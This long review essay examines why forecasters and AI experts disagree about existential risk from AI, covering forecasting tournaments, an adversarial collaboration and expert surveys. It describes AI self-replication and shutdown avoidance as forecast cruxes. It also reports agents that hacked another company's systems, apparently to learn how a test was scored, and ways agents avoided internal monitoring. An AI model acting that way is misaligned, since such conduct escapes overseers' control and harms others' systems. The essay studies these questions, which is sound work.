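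Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

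### Which history to extrapolate

The accuracy study partly supports reasoning from base rates. Individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which such formulas predict well. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than the trend formula.

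The AI forecasts seem to have failed because forecasters chose a poor base rate. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had disappointed before. They also remembered that the internet had affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted. A forecaster who starts from 75 years of exaggerated claims about AI will expect less than one who starts from recent improvements in language models, although both rely on the past.

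Participants also adjusted base rates rather than applying them mechanically. Alexander estimates from past centuries that a natural plague has about a 20% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters said about 4% and the experts about 8%, presumably because medicine has improved. Forecasters have no comparable record of extinction caused by AI to adjust. The surprises of 2025 are a reason to distrust the base rate of AI disappointments, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI would go out of its way to kill people in remote places such as the Sahara.

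### Carrying short-term accuracy over to 2100

Superforecasters have learned to weigh conflicting evidence and avoid overconfidence, and they get regular feedback when they are wrong. If those habits help them forecast elections and wars, they may also help them forecast the next century. Clancy, who wrote before the accuracy study, estimated a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters were right, especially about extinction, and gave three kinds of evidence.

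Participants who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of each group on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. But if people tend to assume that others think as they do, those with unusually high estimates will predict the group badly even if they are right about AI. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

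Clancy also suspected that the experts were pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with asteroids, so a difference in temperament probably affects both answers. Clancy thought it more likely that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that optimists succeed in forecasting tournaments. This is plausible and fits the large share of experts with links to effective altruism, but a pessimistic temperament doesn't show that someone is wrong about AI.

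Clancy's remaining evidence was the experts' track record, which he admitted was scant. In one project, specialists had estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges added up to 2.75 attacks and the low ends to 1.23, but apparently there was only one. The accuracy study weakens this argument, because the tournament's own experts were about as accurate as its superforecasters.

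The study also correlated participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This test used all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. On the AI questions, the more worried group was also more accurate, but the two groups differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the worry was justified.

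In the summer of 2022, skilled forecasters on Metaculus, outside the tournament, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, almost three times the superforecasters' estimate. A year later, the Metaculus estimate had risen to 15%. But faster progress has not raised every estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with 0.35% and 5% from a different group of AI experts in the tournament.

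The same uncertainty now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how these forecasters' success declines as questions become less traditional.

The questions due in 2030 may do little to settle the disagreement either. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so most of the outcomes will fit both sides' forecasts about equally well. In its next project, in 2023, the institute looked for questions on which the two sides expected different answers.

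## The 2023 collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and they agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one about existential risk from AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to assess four possible causes of the disagreement: too little engagement with the other side, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different longer-term expectations, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

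### The participants and their estimates

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found others through a wider search.

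The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They also debated on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative.

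Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not necessarily count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
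| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided researchers are in general. The gap shrank very little, which is more informative than its size.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Little of even this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the political reaction to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth had become more inclined to think that an AI could take over without killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

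*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed account of the work, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. It confirms that neither group changed its long-term estimates, and emphasises that both had named some questions whose answers by 2030 would sway them. Once those answers are known, it will be possible to check whether people who resist arguments also resist evidence.

In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. For example, the concerned participants knew the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for doom lacked evidence from real systems. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the commercial incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that poor engagement is not the main cause of the disagreement, though they call the evidence for this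 "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

"Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics' version of the case for concern left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

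Such stubbornness may be unusual even for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects in various fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which is not possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

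### How the project measured a crux

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one concerned events by about 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their estimate of existential risk if it did. The institute then calculated what their estimate must be if it did not.

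A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to make a difference if it does. The institute combined these requirements in a measure called the *value of information*. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe caused by AI and *C* the possible crux. Then

value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where P(*U* | *C*) is the probability of *U* if *C* happens. *D* measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

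*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The formula uses base-10 logarithms, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if the formula subtracted one percentage from the other.

In the institute's example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice thinks existential catastrophe is 20% likely. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. *D* is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the value of information is

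0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

To interpret this number, the institute compares it with the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The crystal ball would be worth about 0.217 to Alice, so the crux is worth about 2% as much. This is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each person separately, it was worth about 5% of a crystal ball to the median concerned participant and 10% to the median sceptic.

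Some popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

The measure depends on how well people predict their own reactions, and there are signs that they do this poorly. Most concerned participants did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention. Another question concerned two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk if both happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

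The small sample adds more uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated other groups of 11 by repeatedly drawing from the participants at random, and found that the ranking of many questions was largely noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the forecasts and code in *adversarial-collab*, so others can check the rankings or try a different measure.

### The best crux would close a twentieth of the gap

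The question whose answer would most reduce the groups' disagreement was about METR (known to participants as ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic thought it 1% likely.

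Rosenberg and colleagues explain the effect through a typical pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combined into 22%. On the institute's logarithmic scale, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%, which the institute translates into 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in percentage points directly gives a reduction closer to one point.

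A "yes" would make Yael and Blake disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can expect to agree more only because "no" is more likely, and years without these abilities would reassure Yael and bring Yael's view closer to Blake's.

The effect is so small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to be persuaded that it is much higher. If they saw more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, their present estimate should already be above 0.1%.

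But a large crux is still possible when two people expect different things to happen. The institute imagines one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether that growth will happen would remove over 99% of their disagreement. If people disagreed about existential risk only because they disagreed about what AI will soon be able to do, the project should have found a crux like this.

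The results were quite different when participants estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant said 43% and the median sceptic 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

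Two concerned participants disagreed about how growth would affect the risk. Vincent thought it would raise the risk from 13.9% to 60%, because economically useful AI and AI that could destroy the world would have a lot in common. Stella pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control. Such growth would therefore show that people could control very powerful systems, and the risk would fall from 19.8% to 1%. People who agree about how powerful AI will become can still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

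The institute has since tried another way of finding good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to arrange possible events in a branching diagram showing how each would affect the probability of later ones.

### People change their minds when their peers do

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

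For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda) would say that their own estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would respond by lowering their estimate to 6%. The median sceptic would not change theirs. This question would therefore be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical pair by about 10%.

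Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated someone else's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than that they simply followed their group. If someone whose judgement you trust becomes much less worried, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. One sceptic said that the alignment researchers thought so differently that the effect of their changing their minds on the sceptic's own view would depend on their reasons.

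Both explanations allow a disagreement to last a long time. If each side waits for its own experts to change their minds, it may never properly consider a good argument from the other. The concerned group was more open than the sceptics, though, as its median participant counted a change of mind by superforecasters as weak evidence.

### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

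Participants estimated the chance that "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. These similar forecasts are the project's most direct evidence about feasibility, and they count heavily against feasibility as the explanation for this disagreement. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the final estimates imply that the risk once such AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, which is still about 170 times as high.

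The two groups did disagree about another kind of feasibility, whether AI that beats people at most kinds of thinking would soon beat them at everything that matters. The sceptics doubted it. They expected slow progress in robotics and a "long tail" of important tasks that still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars. Some thought AI would run short of useful training data. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The median concerned participant put the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045, and the median sceptic put it at 2450.

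These timelines led Rosenberg and colleagues to look beyond 2100. They asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

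The concerned group put the probability of a bad outcome within a thousand years at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long term. But the two groups may have had different outcomes in mind. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimates for the outcomes short of extinction add up to 7.5% and the concerned group's to 8%, while the estimates for extinction add up to about 0.06% for the sceptics and 15.5% for the concerned group. The project did not ask about extinction separately for later centuries, so the sceptics' 30% may consist mostly of disasters that humanity survives.

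The same pattern appears with smaller harms. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, more than the median expert's 62%.

The two groups still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. A major reason was that they disagreed about what goals AI would have. Concerned participants expected instrumental convergence to make most goals dangerous in a very capable AI. Sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no good reason to expect those rather than harmless ones. One suggested,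 for example, that an AI might spend all its time on pure mathematics.

### Trust in arguments with several steps

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Blake also mentioned earlier fears that had seemed well reasoned, such as the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug. Of the project's findings, this one best fits the tractability explanation, because it concerns whether people can foresee the dangers of AI through general argument.

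Both sides, however, reasoned about long chains of events. The sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group thought it would survive only if many things went right. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. If extinction requires four steps, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.16%. If survival requires four steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the probability of extinction is 76%. Both calculations are valid, so the disagreement is about which outcome to treat as the default.

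The institute does not know whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general. One reader of its summary suggested that they may have to rely on them, because anyone who expects a break with the historical record has to explain why, usually in several steps, whereas a sceptic can simply point to the record. Another reader warned that it would be special pleading if the concerned group reasoned this way only about AI.

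The debates somewhat support the idea that people use whichever kind of argument is available. Concerned participants cited precedents when these helped their case, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived and the rapid growth in computing power. One of them lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly for other human species than they had thought. The sceptics offered theories about why deception would not be worthwhile for an AI and why training on human data would give it human values.

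But two of the cruxes suggest a real difference in habits. The first was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The second was whether there would be a language model that people had strong theoretical reasons to believe would never describe violence. This would lower the concerned estimate to 8%, and several participants said the theoretical reasons were what mattered to them. In both cases the concerned group would trust theory even when it was reassuring, so their trust in theory can't be just a by-product of having to argue for doom.

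I think this is the best evidence of a general habit, but it is weak because the concerned group would choose the experts who judged the alignment solution. The sceptics may therefore have distrusted the judges more than the theory. A better test would give the same people a dispute from another field in which precedent supports the alarming conclusion and theory supports the reassuring one. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the difference persists in other debates.

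Another commenter argued that the cause hardly matters, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That should worry its supporters, but superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they had badly underestimated progress in AI.

The project also hardly tested whether accepting a theoretical argument changes a person's estimate. One sceptic raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, but later lowered it below its original level because they expected regulation to slow AI down.

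### What 2026 has shown about the cruxes

One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. This seems to have been settled in November 2026, when an AI supplied a crucial idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of 2. But neither side had expected to learn much about existential risk from the answer. In the tournament, by contrast, the more worried group had made the better forecasts about AI.

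METR's findings in 2026 bear on the more important crux. In August it published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In October, METR reported that researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

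These findings would probably not meet the crux's wording. The question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities: acquiring resources, making workable plans to copy themselves, and resisting attempts to switch them off outside a controlled environment. Breaking into computers is one way to acquire resources, and avoiding monitoring could help an AI avoid shutdown. Also in October, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models had been low in July, mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a "yes" would be hard to reconcile with that assessment.

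Avoiding shutdown may be the hardest condition to meet, and two concerned participants thought it was. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that leading models run on specialised hardware, so one version of this condition would require a team of human engineers.

Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that sought power, if it had cost at least $10 million. The behaviour METR described comes closer to this crux. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the question's rules, but it is less clear whether a developer has tried to disable a model for that reason, rather than restrict it or pause its training. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 30% after a "yes" and 18% after a "no", while the median sceptic's would be 0.20% and 0.12%.

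If the answer to the METR question were a clear "yes", a concerned participant called Ume would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, while most of the others would become more worried. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI capable of passing such a test would either take over or hide its abilities, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned. Blake said that proof of real harm from instrumental convergence would make only a marginal difference, and that a limited warning might even reduce the risk by alarming people in time.

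## A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts

The concerned and sceptical forecasters of 2023 still disagreed even though they could explain each other's arguments. But few AI researchers have spent weeks studying the case for concern, and many of those with low risk estimates may not know it. Severin Field tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts what they believed about the risks and which AI safety ideas they had come across.

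### The interviews behind the survey

Field based the questions on interviews by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, who spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the participants, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid.

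Most of the interviewees had not heard of AI alignment. Those who had were slightly more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions, but 30 of the 55 people who accepted it had never heard of the field. So people can find the case for concern convincing the first time they hear it, and having heard of alignment is a poor predictor of who will.

### How Field ran the survey

Field took 42 of Gates's interviews, used the AI model Claude to pick out the main objections to AI safety, and reworded the most common ones as nine statements. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts were:

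- the alignment problem;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to check and control systems that are more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence;
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Participants then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

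Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Other researchers have had the same problem. Gates left AI safety out of the invitations, but very few people replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that Grace and colleagues described their 2023 survey only vaguely and offered $50 for taking part, and that 15% of the people they reached responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer that survey after reading the questions because he thought they promoted the idea that AI is an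 existential threat. If many sceptics do the same, surveys will make researchers look more worried than they are.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

For each of seven statements, the table gives the share of all participants who agreed before the reading and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
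| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
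| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

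The evidence for these worldviews is that experts' answers to the statements correlate. This doesn't show that experts form two camps, because a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same correlations. Many experts also mixed the two outlooks. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

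Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn it off. In terms of Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, this is a disagreement about oversight. It matches the most common reasons Gates's interviewees gave for rejecting the argument about shutdown, which were that developers would not give an AI such an objective and that people or other AIs would supervise it.

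The safety researchers' figures are very uncertain, though. Their averages are all whole numbers divided by seven, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey, and they may have learned the same arguments from the same people. The industry averages appear to come from 14 people.

### Whether existing methods can produce AGI

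Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, the survey statement closest to the question of tractability. Safety researchers were more inclined to agree than academics or industry staff, as the tractability explanation predicts.

People who agreed were also less likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of −0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Those who thought AGI was too far away were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (0.33). Both correlations are moderate at best. If views on how far away AGI is were the only link between believing in existing methods and worrying about catastrophe, their correlation would be about 0.31 × 0.33, or 0.10, which is very weak.

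Some participants doubted current methods but were still concerned about risk. At least half agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't agree that existing methods can produce AGI, since 77% agreed with the first statement and only 27% with the second. One participant thought that neural networks would never produce AGI but worried about people using them where they are unsuitable, such as to control a vehicle. Others may expect AGI to come from a different kind of method, as Byrnes does. Because the second statement covers only existing methods, the responses don't show how many experts consider AGI infeasible by any method.

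Gates's interviews are more informative about that. About 22% of the interviewees thought humanity would never develop AGI, most often because they could not see it coming from current progress. They were less likely than the others to accept the two arguments for concern. But most people who rejected at least one of the arguments still expected AGI at some point. So doubting that AGI is possible seems to make people less receptive to the case for concern, but most people who rejected an argument had other reasons.

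These beliefs were not very stable either. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Both the interviews and the survey predate the mathematical results of 2026, so researchers may now be more confident in existing methods than they were then.

### How many experts know the arguments

The abstract of Field's paper reports that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But a table in the paper gives 63% as the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which means that 37% knew at least a little about it. The figures fit together once we look at the answers people could choose:

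| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Never heard of it" or "Heard of it" | 63% |
| "Know a little" | about 16% |
| "Know a fair amount" or "Know it well" | 21% |

The 21% are therefore the people who knew the concept reasonably well, and the abstract wrongly describes them as everyone who had heard of it. The wider point still holds, since a third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with only 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

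However, about half of the participants agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. At least 14% of all participants must have agreed with this even though they had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

### Familiarity and concern

Participants who knew more about AI safety were somewhat less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively with that belief (−0.30) and with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23).

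Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The paper also marks 11 of 15 correlations as statistically significant, including one of −0.10. That appears to be a mistake, because the appendix implies that only about 80 people answered both sets of questions. With that many people, a correlation has to be about 0.22 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only four of the 15 are that strong.

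A few safety researchers could account for much of the link, since their work requires them to know these terms and they were far more worried than everyone else. The unfamiliarity explanation is about ordinary AI researchers, so a better test would be whether academics who knew the terms were more worried than those who did not.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The same problem affects Gates's interviews, in which people who had heard of AI alignment were more likely to accept both arguments.

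Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. A sceptic could use the same data to argue that worried people know too little about machine learning. Participants who were more familiar with Markov random fields, the most specialised of the four machine-learning concepts, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (correlation 0.28). The correlation between this belief and familiarity with instrumental convergence was weaker (−0.14) and not statistically significant. Expertise in machine learning might give people good reasons to expect slow progress, or make them focus too much on the faults of the systems they work with.

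### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field used the readings to test whether hearing the arguments changes people's minds. The four passages were:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies;
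- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews resist change. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment is a weak test of whether sceptics would change their minds if they read the literature they have supposedly missed.

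Gates's interviewees had much more time. Gates contacted 86 of them again five to six months later, and 42 of the 82 who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates did not ask whether it had made them more or less worried. Those who had not accepted the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect. Some of them may have changed their minds later, or they may just have found the discussion interesting.

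*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, measured how people's views changed over a single event. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing for the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, the same 89 people estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

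| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Eight of the ten self-described experts did not change their answers and two lowered them, too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated some counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human data helps language models understand human values.

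But before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates. The unfamiliarity explanation predicts that less familiar people would be less worried. Hearing the arguments at the event then created a difference in the opposite direction from the one in Field's survey, with the less familiar people giving higher estimates.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so it probably included few of the sceptics whom Field wanted to understand. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker expected it, although their answers were anonymous. No comparison group heard a similar talk by a sceptic. If newcomers lowered their estimates just as much after such a talk, the Harvard result would mainly show that people with little background are easy to persuade. Kestin and Soares did not ask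 the audience again months later, so the change may not have lasted.
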